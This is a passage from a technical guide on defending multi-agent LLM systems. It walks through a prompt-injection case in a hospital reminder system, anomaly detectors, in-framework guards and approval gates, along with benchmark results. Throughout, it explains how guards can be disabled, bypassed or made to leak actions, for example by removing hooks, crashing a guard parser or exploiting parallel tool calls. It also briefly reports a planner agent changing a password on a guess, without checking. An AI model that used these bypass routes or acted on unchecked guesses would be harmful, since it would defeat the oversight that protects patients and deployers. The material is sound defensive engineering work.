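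FIDES can handle some of these cases by having the quarantined model choose from a fixed set of options, such as "cancel" or "reschedule". The planner then acts on the choice. This works only if the developer can list the options beforehand. An open-ended task such as "read this file and follow its instructions" conflicts with the system's purpose. Several banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel, banking and Slack use, have this form. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks as data-dependent, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

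A planner may also guess about data it can't see. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, but the subject lines were hidden from it. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without asking to see the subject line. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no policy forbade it.

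Costa and colleagues study a single planner with tools. In a group of agents, a developer could treat each agent's reply as a tool result and label it. Once the analyst had read untrusted text, its replies would be untrusted too, and the planner would receive only references to them. The planner and analyst could then no longer discuss a finding in free text, which is much of the reason to use several agents.

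### Quarantine after an alarm

Suppose a guard on tool calls has just blocked an email from `outreach_admin` that contained patient records. A full quarantine has six steps:

1. Confirm the trigger. A blocked email with patient records to an unknown address is enough by itself. A high score from an anomaly detector is weaker evidence, so it might only hold the agent's outgoing messages until another check finishes.
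2. Stop delivery in both directions. The manager should neither broadcast the agent's messages nor send it new ones, and shared memory should refuse its reads and writes.
3. Revoke its credentials at the services that accept them, and cancel any tool calls waiting to run. An agent that can't post to the group may still be able to send email.
4. Hold its unfinished work, with a record of which reminders have gone out. Passing the work straight to another agent would expose that agent to the same SMS tool and the same injected sentence.
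5. Decide which earlier messages to trust. The search should start from the first untrusted text the agent read, and the suspect copies need the clean-up described for the shared history.
6. Readmit the agent after someone has found and removed the cause. It should start with a clean history and repeat the held task without live tools before it gets its credentials back.

The deployer can stop sending data to an opaque agent and revoke the credentials it issued to that agent. It can't check whether the agent's owner has fixed the problem that led to the isolation, so it has to trust the owner if it readmits the agent.

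### Detectors that treat the conversation as a graph

Several research systems automatically flag agents whose replies don't fit the rest of the conversation. They treat agents as nodes in a graph and messages as edges between them, and they compare replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network to detect attacks, using conversations with labelled attackers. The network represents each agent as a list of numbers, which it repeatedly updates using the numbers of neighbouring agents and the messages between them. After each round of conversation, it estimates the probability that each agent is under attack and removes the outgoing links of those it flags.

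In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents answered common-sense questions in a star layout, with one agent at the centre, while attackers among them argued for wrong answers. Without a defence, the attack success rate, meaning the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly, rose from 29.06% to 48.75% after three rounds. With the G-Safeguard detector, it ended at 29.06%, the same as at the start. In a group of 65 agents, a version of the detector trained on groups of eight cut the final rate from 50.77% to 11.54%.

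The results for attacks through tools are less consistent. With GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the training conversations, G-Safeguard cut the attack success rate from between 26% and 48% to about 3% or 4%, depending on the layout. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four layouts. The detector may have learned how GPT-4o-mini in particular behaves under attack. Cutting the links between agents also can't stop an agent from misusing its own tools.

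Labelled attacks are hard to obtain, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained only on normal conversations and created artificial anomalies by adding noise to the embeddings. For each agent $i$ of $N$, BlindGuard combines its reply, the average of its neighbours' replies and the average of the whole group into a representation $z_i$. The anomaly score is

$$s_i=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)$$

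where sim measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its score.

BlindGuard cut the success rate of prompt injection on the common-sense questions from 33–50% to 22–30%. Its AUC, the chance that a compromised agent scores higher than a normal one, was 75–86%. G-Safeguard's AUC was at least 99% on the attack it was trained to detect. When Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memory, its AUC fell to 60–64%, while BlindGuard's was 73–79%. BlindGuard therefore seems the better choice against unknown attacks, but its scores are weak grounds for removing an agent because they wrongly rank about a quarter of the pairs of compromised and normal agents.

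The test also made BlindGuard's task easier than it would be in practice, because exactly three agents were compromised each time and BlindGuard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In a group without an attacker, the same rule would remove three honest agents. A variant that flags only agents scoring above a fixed threshold avoids this. It did about as well in most layouts, but clearly worse in some. In the star layout, for example, the attack success rate with poisoned memory was 15.67% with the threshold and 9.33% when BlindGuard always flagged three agents.

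*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang) scores agents by how hard their behaviour is to reconstruct. Its model compresses the replies and links from all rounds so far, then tries to rebuild the current round from the compressed version. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error and repeats the process after the next round. The tests mostly used four agents without separate roles. When one agent was under attack, GPT-4o groups answered 81.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly with GUARDIAN, compared with 70.2% in an ordinary debate. DyLAN, an existing framework without a dedicated defence, reached 80.1%, so most of that gain doesn't require GUARDIAN.

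All three detectors need messages from the whole group. A wrapper on `outreach_admin` can't compute the group average or detect that two distant agents have started to repeat the same phrase. In an AG2 group chat, the natural place for such a detector is the manager. But because the manager broadcasts messages to every agent, all agents have the same neighbours, and the links show little about who influenced whom. A detector in the manager would also miss the email in the earlier hospital run.

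HospitalGPT is a poor fit for these detectors because its agents do different jobs, so their messages differ even when nothing is wrong. In a group of three, the majority can also be compromised. Suppose two agents repeat the injected instruction and have a similarity of 0.9, while the honest agent has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. With BlindGuard's formula, each compromised agent scores $-(1+0.9+0.3)/3\approx-0.73$ and the honest one scores $-(1+0.3+0.3)/3\approx-0.53$, the highest and therefore most suspicious score. G-Safeguard identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy among agents with different roles, but those agents were all answering the same questions.

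### What isolation costs

Isolation by design prevents agents from correcting some of each other's errors. In a shared chat, the planner might notice that the analyst has looked up the wrong condition, but it can't if it receives only "two patients found". This is a reason to try removing particular fields, such as social security numbers, before removing whole messages.

Quarantine does no harm until it removes an agent, but it sometimes removes the wrong one. In GUARDIAN's tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, between 8% and 31% of the removed agents had been correct. Zhou and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the other agents can do the same work and GUARDIAN removes only one per round. Even among interchangeable agents, the benefit shrank in larger groups. On maths questions without an attacker, accuracy with GUARDIAN fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, although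 an undefended debate still did worse, at 37.2%. HospitalGPT has no spare analyst, so wrongly removing one stops the task.

Removing the planner is worse, because the remaining agents lose their instructions as well. An attacker who can't steal any data might still shut the system down by making the planner look compromised. A standby planner helps only if it starts from a clean checkpoint. For routine work such as appointment reminders, ordinary code can follow a fixed sequence of looking up the patients, requesting the texts and sending them. The hospital then doesn't need a planner model, so one fewer model reads the injected sentence.

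## Putting checks inside the framework's reply loop

A wrapper would have missed the email in the unsafe hospital run, because `outreach_admin` sent it and returned a harmless reply within one turn. A check inside the reply loop can read the SMS tool's output before the model does and stop the email before the email tool runs. But the check is part of the framework's code, so it works only if that code runs the way the developer expects.

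### Ways into the AG2 Classic loop

A developer can register a reply function, register a hook, or override one of the methods that produce and deliver replies.

| Method | What it adds to a wrapper's view | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reply function at the front of the list | The whole history with the sender, including tool requests, before the agent runs a tool or calls its model | Whatever the later reply functions produce |
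| Hook | The list of messages just before the agent replies, or the finished message just before `send` stores it | Any step without a hook |
| Override of `generate_reply` | The complete reply step, with a chance to reject the result and ask for another | Steps inside the original method, unless the developer overrides those too |
| Override of the manager's `run_chat` | The author, recipients and order of all messages, before the broadcast | What each agent does during its turn |

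Registering a reply function takes the least code:

```
def guard_reply(recipient, messages=None, sender=None, config=None):
    verdict = detect(messages, reader=recipient.name)
    if verdict.action == "block":
        return True, notice(verdict.reason)  # final: no tool or model runs
    return False, None                       # go on to the next function

outreach_admin.register_reply([ConversableAgent, None], guard_reply, position=0)
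```

The list in the last line is the trigger, which determines whose messages activate the function. AG2 uses the same trigger and position to give its own document-processing agent a special reply function.

This guard is easy to disable by accident. New reply functions go to the front by default, so one registered later without a position runs before the guard. If that function returns a final reply, the guard never runs. Blocking a reply also leaves the harmful message in the agent's history, so if the guard examines only the newest message, the model would read the blocked one on the agent's next turn.

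The trigger can also cause a guard to miss messages. One example from Director-AI, a third-party guard library, installs a guard on a reviewer agent with the trigger `["researcher", None]`. If the developer later adds an analyst, the analyst's messages won't activate the guard. In a group chat, the manager sends the reviewer every message, so this trigger might not work there at all, even though the library's documentation says the guard is for group chats.

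Overriding a method gives more control. AG2's *agentchat.conversable_agent*, an older reference page, recommends overriding `generate_reply` to change automatic replies and `execute_function` to change how an agent runs a function. Overriding `execute_function` would let a guard inspect the email request immediately before execution. An override should normally call the original method. According to AG2, only one of its four standard hooks runs outside `generate_reply`, so a subclass that completely replaces `generate_reply` disables the other three.

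### Equivalents in other frameworks

Other frameworks offer similar places for a check under different names.

| Framework | Around the model | Around a tool call | Between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A wrapper around the node function, or `before_model` and `after_model` middleware from LangChain | A wrapper around the tool node, or `wrap_tool_call` | A check on the edge or the state update |
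| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input guardrails on the first agent of a run, output guardrails on the last | Tool guardrails, or an approval setting on the tool | An `input_filter` on a handoff |
| Google Agent Development Kit | `before_model_callback` and `after_model_callback` | `before_tool_callback` and `after_tool_callback` | `before_agent_callback`, or a plugin that covers all agents |

These checks run at different times, which their names don't make clear. In the OpenAI SDK's late 2025 releases, input guardrails ran in parallel with the agent by default, so a tool could finish before the guardrail returned its result. In Google's kit, a callback can run before a tool, and if it returns a result, the framework uses that result instead of calling the tool. A deployer should test whether a check can prevent a step before relying on it to do so.

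AG2 v1.0 replaces Classic's entry points with middleware. According to AG2's *Beta Middleware*, the framework creates a new middleware instance at the start of each turn. A guard that tracks denials across turns therefore needs to store them outside the instance.

### AG2's guardrails and safeguard policy

AG2 Classic has two built-in systems for checks. One is guardrails, which the developer registers for an individual agent's input or output. A guardrail uses either a regular expression or an LLM to decide whether a message is acceptable. If the check fires, the framework posts a short activation message and passes control to a chosen agent. A guardrail can observe about as much as a wrapper can, but its response is better because the user hears from an agent that can explain the refusal.

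AG2's example patterns need work before anyone relies on them. The one meant to detect sensitive information looks for the lower-case letters "ssn", the words "social security" or a 16-digit card number. Unlike the other two patterns in the example, it is case-sensitive, so it would miss "SSN". It would also miss a bare social security number such as 123-45-6789.

A safeguard policy covers the whole application. It is a dictionary or JSON file in which each rule names a source and a destination, a detection method (a pattern or an LLM), and an action. The rules can cover messages between agents, the inputs and outputs of tools and models, and human input. The developer applies the policy by passing it to the function that starts the group chat.

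Safeguards also fix a problem with the before-send hook, which never receives the analyst's and the planner's names together because the manager relays the message. AG2's *SafeguardEnforcer*, the reference for the class that enforces the policy, shows that group chats use a separate check that receives both the author's and the recipient's names, while the before-send hook handles only direct messages. The class also installs hooks around tool calls, model calls and human input, none of which are among the four standard hooks.

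### The policy applied to HospitalGPT

The hospital policy has two rules. One masks phone and social security numbers in messages from `data_analyst` to `planner`. The other uses an LLM to check the SMS tool's output for prompt injection before `outreach_admin` receives it, and blocks the output if the LLM finds any.

Anyone who copies the policy from AG2's documentation should correct the first rule's pattern. Its Python code uses a raw string with doubled backslashes, as in `r"phone:\\s*\\d{3}-\\d{4}"`. In a regular expression, `\\` matches an actual backslash, so this pattern looks for text like `phone:\\ddd-\dddd` and can't match "phone: 555-0123". The doubled backslashes would be right in a JSON file, where each pair stands for one. In a Python raw string, each pair should be a single backslash. A shorter pattern also works for these records:

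```
r"(phone|ssn):\s*[\d-]+"
```

It matches either label followed by any run of digits and hyphens.

AG2's log contains a successful match, so it presumably comes from a run with the correct pattern. The mistake matters because the framework would still load the faulty rule and report it as active, while the planner would receive the numbers.

With a working pattern, the trace goes like this:

1. AG2 reports that it has loaded one rule for messages between agents and one for the agents' environment.
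2. The analyst posts the two patient records. The pattern matches on the link to the planner, and the framework masks the numbers in the planner's copy.
3. `outreach_admin` receives the complete records, because no rule covers its link to the analyst.
4. The SMS tool returns the reminder with the injected sentence. The LLM check recognises the injection, and a notice replaces the entire output.
5. The planner ends the chat.

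The histories that AG2 prints confirm the result. The planner's history has no phone or social security numbers. The history for `outreach_admin` doesn't have the injected sentence, but it still has the social security numbers. A second masking rule, on the link from the analyst to `outreach_admin`, could remove those and keep the phone numbers.

The run also fails to send any patient a message, because the block removes the friendly reminder along with the attack and the planner has instructions to terminate after any safeguard violation. Stopping is a reasonable way to fail, but a hospital with a persistently compromised tool would send no reminders. Masking only the injected sentence might save the task, although AG2's LLM-based masking would have another model read and rewrite the attacker's text.

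`outreach_admin` has instructions in its system message to report what patient information it receives. If it does so in the group chat, the phone numbers reach the planner over another link, which the policy doesn't check. The enforcer's code accepts `*` as a source, so a rule for messages from any agent to the planner should cover that link. The guard also writes the matched phone number to its log, where anyone with access to the console can read it. An LLM check for patient data would create another copy, because it has to send the data to the guard's model.

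### Typed messages and temporal rules in Maris

AG2 credits its safeguards to an earlier version of the paper on Maris, the policy system by Cui and colleagues. Maris's rules now refer to the typed fields of the agents' messages instead of searching text for sensitive data.

The developer first needs a list of the messages each agent may send and the tools it may call. An LLM can draft the message formats from the agents' system prompts. For example, a `patient_query_result` message has a task identifier, a list of patients and a count. Each agent's model must then produce output in these formats. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, Maris returns an error to the model and lets it retry a limited number of times.

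Maris records each valid action as an event, which its rules can refer to. The rules are formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about data and the timing of events. Its most useful operator here is ONCE. At time $t$,

$$\text{ONCE}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$$

is true if $\varphi$ was true at some time between $a$ and $b$ seconds earlier. The hospital can use it to require a fresh patient query before any outreach message:

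$$\text{outreach}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\;\text{ONCE}_{[0,3600]}\;\text{query}(y)$$

This rule blocks messages that rely on data more than an hour old, because the patient may have opted out or changed phone number since. A filter that reads one message at a time can't apply it, because the evidence is in the record of earlier events.

When an agent proposes an action, Maris adds it to a copy of the event log and checks the copy for rule violations with an existing tool, MonPoly. Depending on the rule, Maris then blocks the action, masks certain fields or logs a warning. Tool calls go through this check before they run.

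For group chats, Maris overrides `run_chat` to check each message once per recipient. A message to three agents becomes three events, and Maris splits a list of patients into one event per patient. The manager can therefore send the full records to the outreach agent and a masked version to the supervisor.

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on three systems: a fuller version of HospitalGPT, the supply-chain assistant OptiGuide, and a travel-booking system. Each had 20 tasks, and all agents used GPT-4o-mini. In passive privacy attacks, one compromised agent recorded the messages it received. In active attacks, it also sent injected prompts that asked for data.

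| System and attack | Violations without Maris | Violations with Maris | Tasks completed with Maris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, passive | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospital, active | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel, passive | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Travel, active | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Without Maris, AG2's `GroupChat` exposed sensitive data by default. In the hospital system, the compromised epidemiologist agent received patient data through the broadcast without requesting it. In the travel system, the hotel agent received customers' passport numbers and dates of birth, which it doesn't need for a booking. Cui and colleagues reported the problem to AG2's developers.

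Maris also caught every violation of the time and consent rules. The main concern is that the attacks, which used four standard injection templates, didn't target a gap in fixed rules. A rule that forbids a certain message to a certain agent will block it every time, but it won't catch a phone number that an agent types into a free-text field of another, permitted message. A smaller concern is that each system was tested on only 20 tasks, so zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

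The rules can also be wrong. OptiGuide needs a supplier's consent to use its data, and the formula requires that the supplier has consented at some point and has never revoked consent. A supplier that revokes consent and later grants it again would stay blocked forever. The formula should instead require that no revocation has occurred since the most recent consent. MonPoly can reliably check a formula against the log, but it can't detect that the formula differs from what the developer meant. In a small test, GPT-4o wrote two policies ten times each. All 20 formulas caught the violations, but one also blocked a legitimate workflow because it was missing a pair of quotation marks.

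The checks took 4.87% of the running time on average, ranging from 1.1% for OptiGuide to 9.3% for the travel system. Cui and colleagues give the mean delay as 946 milliseconds in the text but 810 in a table. Each check took about 15 milliseconds in OptiGuide, 23 in the hospital system and 34 in the travel system, which also made the most checks. Checking rules about time requires reading the whole event log, so each check probably takes longer as a chat grows. The instructions that make the models use fixed message formats add further delay.

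These results don't apply to AG2's built-in safeguards. The documented policy format has no typed messages or temporal rules, and it relies on patterns or an LLM to recognise sensitive data.

### How in-loop checks fail

In-loop checks often fail because they don't cover every agent. AG2's enforcer creates hooks for agents by name, and only for the types of rule that apply to each one. If a developer renames `outreach_admin` without updating the policy, the rule for the SMS tool's output may no longer apply to anything. An agent that starts inside a nested chat may also have no hooks.

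A framework may pass only some of its hooks on to new agents. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes the rules for Azure SRE Agent, an agent for running cloud services. A child agent inherits the system-wide hooks that run before and after tool calls, but not those that run when an agent starts or stops, so a stop hook that reviews final answers would miss the child's answers. The child also can't pause to ask the user for approval. If a hook requests approval after a tool call, the runtime withholds the output and tells the child to try another approach, but the tool has already run.

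A guard can also crash the agent it protects. AG2's LLM guardrails expect the guard model to answer in JSON. If the answer contains a field named `guardrail`, the parser fails because the framework supplies its own value under the same name, and the error stops the agent's loop. The contributor obchain reported this in AG2's pull request 2880, *fix(guardrails): strip stray guardrail field when parsing LLM JSON*. The proposed fix, still open in May 2026, removes the extra field before AG2 builds the result.

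Stopping is safer than delivering an unchecked message, but an attacker might be able to trigger the error with a message that gets the guard model to include that field. If a developer catches the error and lets the chat continue, the attacker could use the same trick to switch off the check, so the error handler should return a block notice.

Upgrades can break in-loop checks too. A subclass with a modified copy of `run_chat` won't receive later changes to the original method. AG2's group chat also runs its own safeguards through an internal method, `_run_inter_agent_guardrails`, and if the copied code doesn't call it, those safeguards could stop working without an error. The move to v1.0 is easier to notice because the new `Agent` class requires developers to rewrite their checks.

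An in-loop guard usually runs in the same process as the agents. A tool registered with AG2 Classic is an ordinary Python function, so a compromised tool could search the program's memory for the agents and remove their hooks. AG2 also provides a function for legitimate use, `reset_safeguard_policy`, that removes all safeguards. The threat model for Maris includes malicious tools that try to collect data, but defending against a tool that can change the guard's code is harder and calls for running the guard or the tool in a separate process.

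### Approval gates that don't hold actions back

A framework can run a check at the right time and still fail to enforce the check's decision. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the controls that let a person approve, cancel or time out an agent's actions in six frameworks, including Microsoft Agent Framework but not AG2.

Suppose the hospital's model requests two actions at once: an email that needs a person's approval and a batch of text messages that doesn't. The framework pauses the email and asks the person what to do, but it sends the texts in the meantime. If the person sees something suspicious and clicks "reject", the texts have already gone out. Khan calls this a sibling leak and found it in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action.

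| Framework | Another action runs during the approval pause | A completed action runs again after the pause | An action finishes after cancellation | An action finishes after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
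| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not reported | Yes | Yes, while the caller waits |

In the Python frameworks, cancellation fails for tools that run on a separate thread, because the framework can't interrupt that thread. LangGraph repeats actions because it reruns the whole step after a pause. If a step sends a patient a reminder and then pauses for approval, the patient gets the reminder twice.

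Khan also ran four live models through LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action ran while the system was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs and DeepSeek for none. This happened whenever a model requested the actions together. A faster human response wouldn't prevent this, because the action finishes in the same step that starts the pause.

Khan used three tasks that were likely to trigger the leak, and the test program put the approval on one branch and the action on another, so the 215 runs don't estimate how often this happens in practice. In a separate test with 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph held back all 363 actions that came after the gate on the same branch. On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, models usually made changes one at a time. But when a task clearly required two actions, such as deploying software and notifying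 a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage simultaneous requests. After reading an injected support ticket, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by putting a separate approval directly before every consequential action. That setup needs testing too, because LangGraph has an open issue in which answering one of two pending approvals in a step makes the whole step run again.

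Khan's own solution is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before a tool carries it out. It identifies an action by its run and a key, such as `reminder:P12345:7-October`, and applies these rules in order:

1. Refuse the action if someone has cancelled the run.
2. Refuse it if SoundGate has already released the same action.
3. Refuse it if a person has rejected it.
4. Hold it if it needs approval and nobody has decided yet.
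5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework has to reuse the same key when it repeats a step, or SoundGate can't detect the duplicate. With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked an action, and each check took about a millisecond.

SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to it, that tool acts without permission, just as it would if its hook were missing. Khan therefore also tested network restrictions that let tools connect only to SoundGate. Then a forgotten tool gets an error when it tries to reach anything else, and the developer discovers the mistake the first time the tool runs. An in-loop hook can't provide this protection by itself.

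Khan acknowledges that a framework could enforce approvals internally by building in the same kind of check, as long as every action has to wait for it. The advantage of a separate gate is that the deployer can install it without waiting for each framework's developers to add the check.

### One check before the reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues for checking an agent's work only once, just before it delivers its final reply. A long task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and having a model review each one would slow the agent considerably. Frameworks offer different hooks, but most have a point where the final reply is ready. A guard that reads the whole record at the end can also spot a pattern that no single step reveals.

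In this design, a proxy copies the agent's tool calls, results and other events as they happen, without interrupting the agent. When the reply is ready, the system holds it while a guard model reads the full record and decides whether to release or block the reply. A filter on the final text would receive only the reply itself, "Reminders are ready for both patients".

The check therefore does not stop the email with the patient records, or any payments, file deletions or messages between agents that happen before the reply. In a multi-agent system, the injected sentence could spread through the whole group before the reply is checked, although the check could still raise an alarm that starts a quarantine.

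The evaluation leaves out these cases. The researchers tested only harms that the final reply itself would cause, such as revealing a hidden prompt. They kept just 35 cases from one benchmark because many of its attacks do their damage earlier, through outside actions. Even on these more favourable cases, the larger guard model, with 4 billion parameters, missed many attacks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe replies without a guard | With Llama Guard 3 | With AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) |
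|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard (prompt theft) | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The comparison doesn't include how often the guards blocked safe replies, so we can't tell whether the lower numbers came with more false alarms.

The guard also takes longer than its reported sub-second time to first word suggests, because it writes an analysis as well as a judgment. On AgentHazard, the larger model produced about 493 tokens per decision at about 0.02 seconds each, so a full decision took around 10 seconds. A user might accept that delay once at the end of a long task, but checking each of 50 tool calls would add more than eight minutes.

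A slow model is poorly suited to checking every tool call, but fixed rules are much faster. Maris made 14 checks in the hospital system in about a third of a second. A developer can use such rules to check every email or payment before it goes out, and save the slower review of the whole record for the final reply.

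## Testing whether the guards cover the system

A renamed agent, a missing hook or a doubled backslash can disable a guard without causing an error, so the configuration alone doesn't show whether the guards work. A deployer has to test whether the content on each channel reaches a guard, which takes only a few runs. The deployer also has to test whether the guards stop attacks without stopping ordinary work, which takes far more runs because models behave differently from run to run and attackers can vary their wording.

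### The procedure

1. List every channel in the installed system, including those that no guard is meant to cover.
2. Plant a different harmless marker in each channel and record which guards log it.
3. Test one type of threat at a time. Run each attack without guards first, because an attack that fails anyway tells nothing about the guards.
4. Run the same ordinary tasks with and without guards, and compare the results task by task.
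5. Measure the delay under a realistic load, and count the checks that time out.
6. Repeat the tests after every upgrade of the framework. A new model or a new agent is a good reason to repeat them too.

The list of channels can start with the seven used in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues defined these seven channels for AgentLeak: final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs (including visible reasoning), and files or other artifacts. A group chat also needs an entry for the choice of the next speaker, and every system needs one for prompts sent to an outside model provider.

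Agents can also act without calling a registered tool. If `outreach_admin` can run code, it can open a network connection without going through the email tool, and a guard on that tool will log nothing. *guardscope* tests for this by comparing a guard's decision log with a record from the operating system's kernel, which handles every file and network operation. It runs a fixed set of tasks covering up to 15 kinds of action path and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. A simpler test replaces the real tools with harmless stand-ins that record what they receive, but it will miss actions that don't go through the tools.

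### Planting the markers

A marker is a unique string such as `MK-SMS-7Q2X`. In HospitalGPT, a deployer could plant markers in nine places. The last column shows which rule in AG2's example policy, if any, covers each place.

| Channel | Where the marker goes | Rule in the hospital policy |
|---|---|---|
| Admin to manager | The admin's request | None |
| Input to the patient tool | The medical condition | None |
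| Output of the patient tool | The name in an invented record | None |
| `data_analyst` to `planner` | The analyst's message | Masks phone and social security numbers |
| `data_analyst` to `outreach_admin` | The same message | None |
| Output of the SMS tool | The reminder | LLM check for prompt injection |
| `outreach_admin` to `planner` | The agent's report | None |
| Prompt to an outside model | The planner's system message | None |
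| Context variables | A new variable | None |

Seven of the nine channels have no guard. Some of these gaps may be acceptable, but each should be deliberate. The analyst's message carries the same marker to both recipients, so the guard's log has to include the recipient's name to distinguish the two channels.

Many guards log only violations and would ignore a harmless marker, so the deployer can add a temporary rule to each guard that matches any text starting with `MK-`. If the rule blocks the marker instead of only logging it, the test also shows whether the guard can act in time. The marker should appear in the guard's log but not at its destination. A blocking test would expose an approval gate that lets other actions through while it waits.

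The marker also has to fit the channel. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, final outputs, messages and logs are free text, where agents often paraphrase values, while tool inputs and shared memory have separate, typed fields. In a field that accepts only integers, the marker has to be a distinctive number instead of a string.

Paraphrasing can remove a test marker before it reaches a guard, which makes a working guard look broken. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study that uses markers to trace agents back to their owners, measured how often markers survive ordinary processing of web pages. Each visible marker it reports survived more than 60% of the time when an LLM extracted the content, so some were lost. To prevent such losses, the deployer can temporarily replace the agents' models with a script that returns fixed messages and tool requests. The script also ensures that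 the test uses every channel, which a live model might not do.

*AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for leaks and prompt injection, adds a control. Its test program places a generated marker in data that the requester isn't allowed to see, then runs a matching case without the marker. In the hospital, the marker could go in a patient record that the planner is barred from reading. If the planner's output contains the marker, the record has leaked, and the test doesn't need an LLM judge to detect it. If the marker also appears in the control run, it probably came from a cache or an old history.

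The marker test shows that a guard receives the content, but the guard may still fail to recognise an attack. For example, with the faulty pattern from AG2's documentation, a temporary rule on the same link would find the marker, but the real rule would let the phone numbers through. Testing each guard therefore also requires a sample of what it is supposed to catch, such as an invented patient record in the real format.

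### What zero successes can show

Suppose none of 20 attacks succeeds. If each attack has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 attempts, the bound is 13.9%. A guard that lets through attacks at that rate, about one in seven, would still pass such a test 5% of the time. An attacker who made five independent attempts against it would succeed at least once about 53% of the time.

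| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Besides independence, the bound assumes that the test attacks resemble future ones. Twenty copies of one injected sentence with different patient names provide much less evidence than 20 different attacks, because a guard that recognises one copy will probably recognise the rest.

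Comparing two guards takes even more runs, unless the deployer tests both on the same tasks. The deployer can then calculate the difference between their results on each task, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others.

### How MAS-Guard combines two layers of checks

MAS-Guard provides the most direct comparison so far between checks inside agents and checks around them. Its inner layer, A-Guard, attaches to an agent's execution hooks and has three checks. The first looks for prompt injection in the user's message, and the second looks for it in tool results. The third tests whether any tool call that the developer hasn't marked as read-only serves the user's task. Each check is a prompt for Gemma 4 26B, a separate model from the one that runs the agent. In unclear cases, the checks allow the event.

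The outer layer enforces policies that the application's owner writes. An *Agent Charter* describes one agent's role, the message formats it accepts, the topics and kinds of data it may receive or send, and its capabilities. A *Control Plane* links each running agent to a charter and lists the permitted routes between agents. Ordinary code checks the routes, formats and capabilities, while a model judges whether the content of a message fits the charter.

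Kachuee and colleagues illustrate this with an application that looks up department statistics and emails a summary. An orchestrator gives the lookup to a database agent and the email to a notification agent. If a database record contains an injected instruction, A-Guard can stop the instruction before the database agent reads it. If the instruction gets through, the route check can stop the database agent from contacting the email service directly, and the content check can block a message containing private records.

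Both layers can respond to an event in four ways: allow it, return feedback so that the agent can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block it. The tests had no simulated user, so MAS-Guard withheld every action that needed confirmation. In practice, a user who approves too readily would let more attacks through, while a careful user would approve some of the legitimate actions that MAS-Guard withheld.

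### What the six benchmarks show

Four of the benchmarks involve several agents. ACIArena tests malicious instructions that spread between agents, and AgentLeak tests for leaks of private data. TAMAS covers attacks such as impersonation and collusion in fields including healthcare and finance. OmniLeak uses an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. Its original code and data weren't available, so Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt and extended it. The other two, Agent Security Bench and OverThink, use a single agent.

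The table shows the attack success rate for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates, weighted by the number of attack runs.

| Benchmark | Attack runs | No guard | Checks inside agents only | Checks between agents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 1,000 | 24.0% | 23.8% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | 666 | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
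| OmniLeak | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TAMAS | 355 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,270 | 44.6% | 15.0% | 38.9% | 13.2% |
| OverThink | 2,324 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| All six | 6,615 | 27.1% | 7.8% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| The four multi-agent benchmarks (arithmetic) | 3,021 | 14.0% | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| The two single-agent benchmarks (arithmetic) | 3,594 | 38.1% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 4.7% |

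On the four multi-agent benchmarks, the checks between agents cut the rate from 14.0% to 5.1%, and adding the checks inside agents lowers it only to 5.0%. Across all six benchmarks, however, the checks inside agents seem to account for nearly all of the reduction, because 54% of the attack runs come from single-agent benchmarks, where there are no messages between agents to check.

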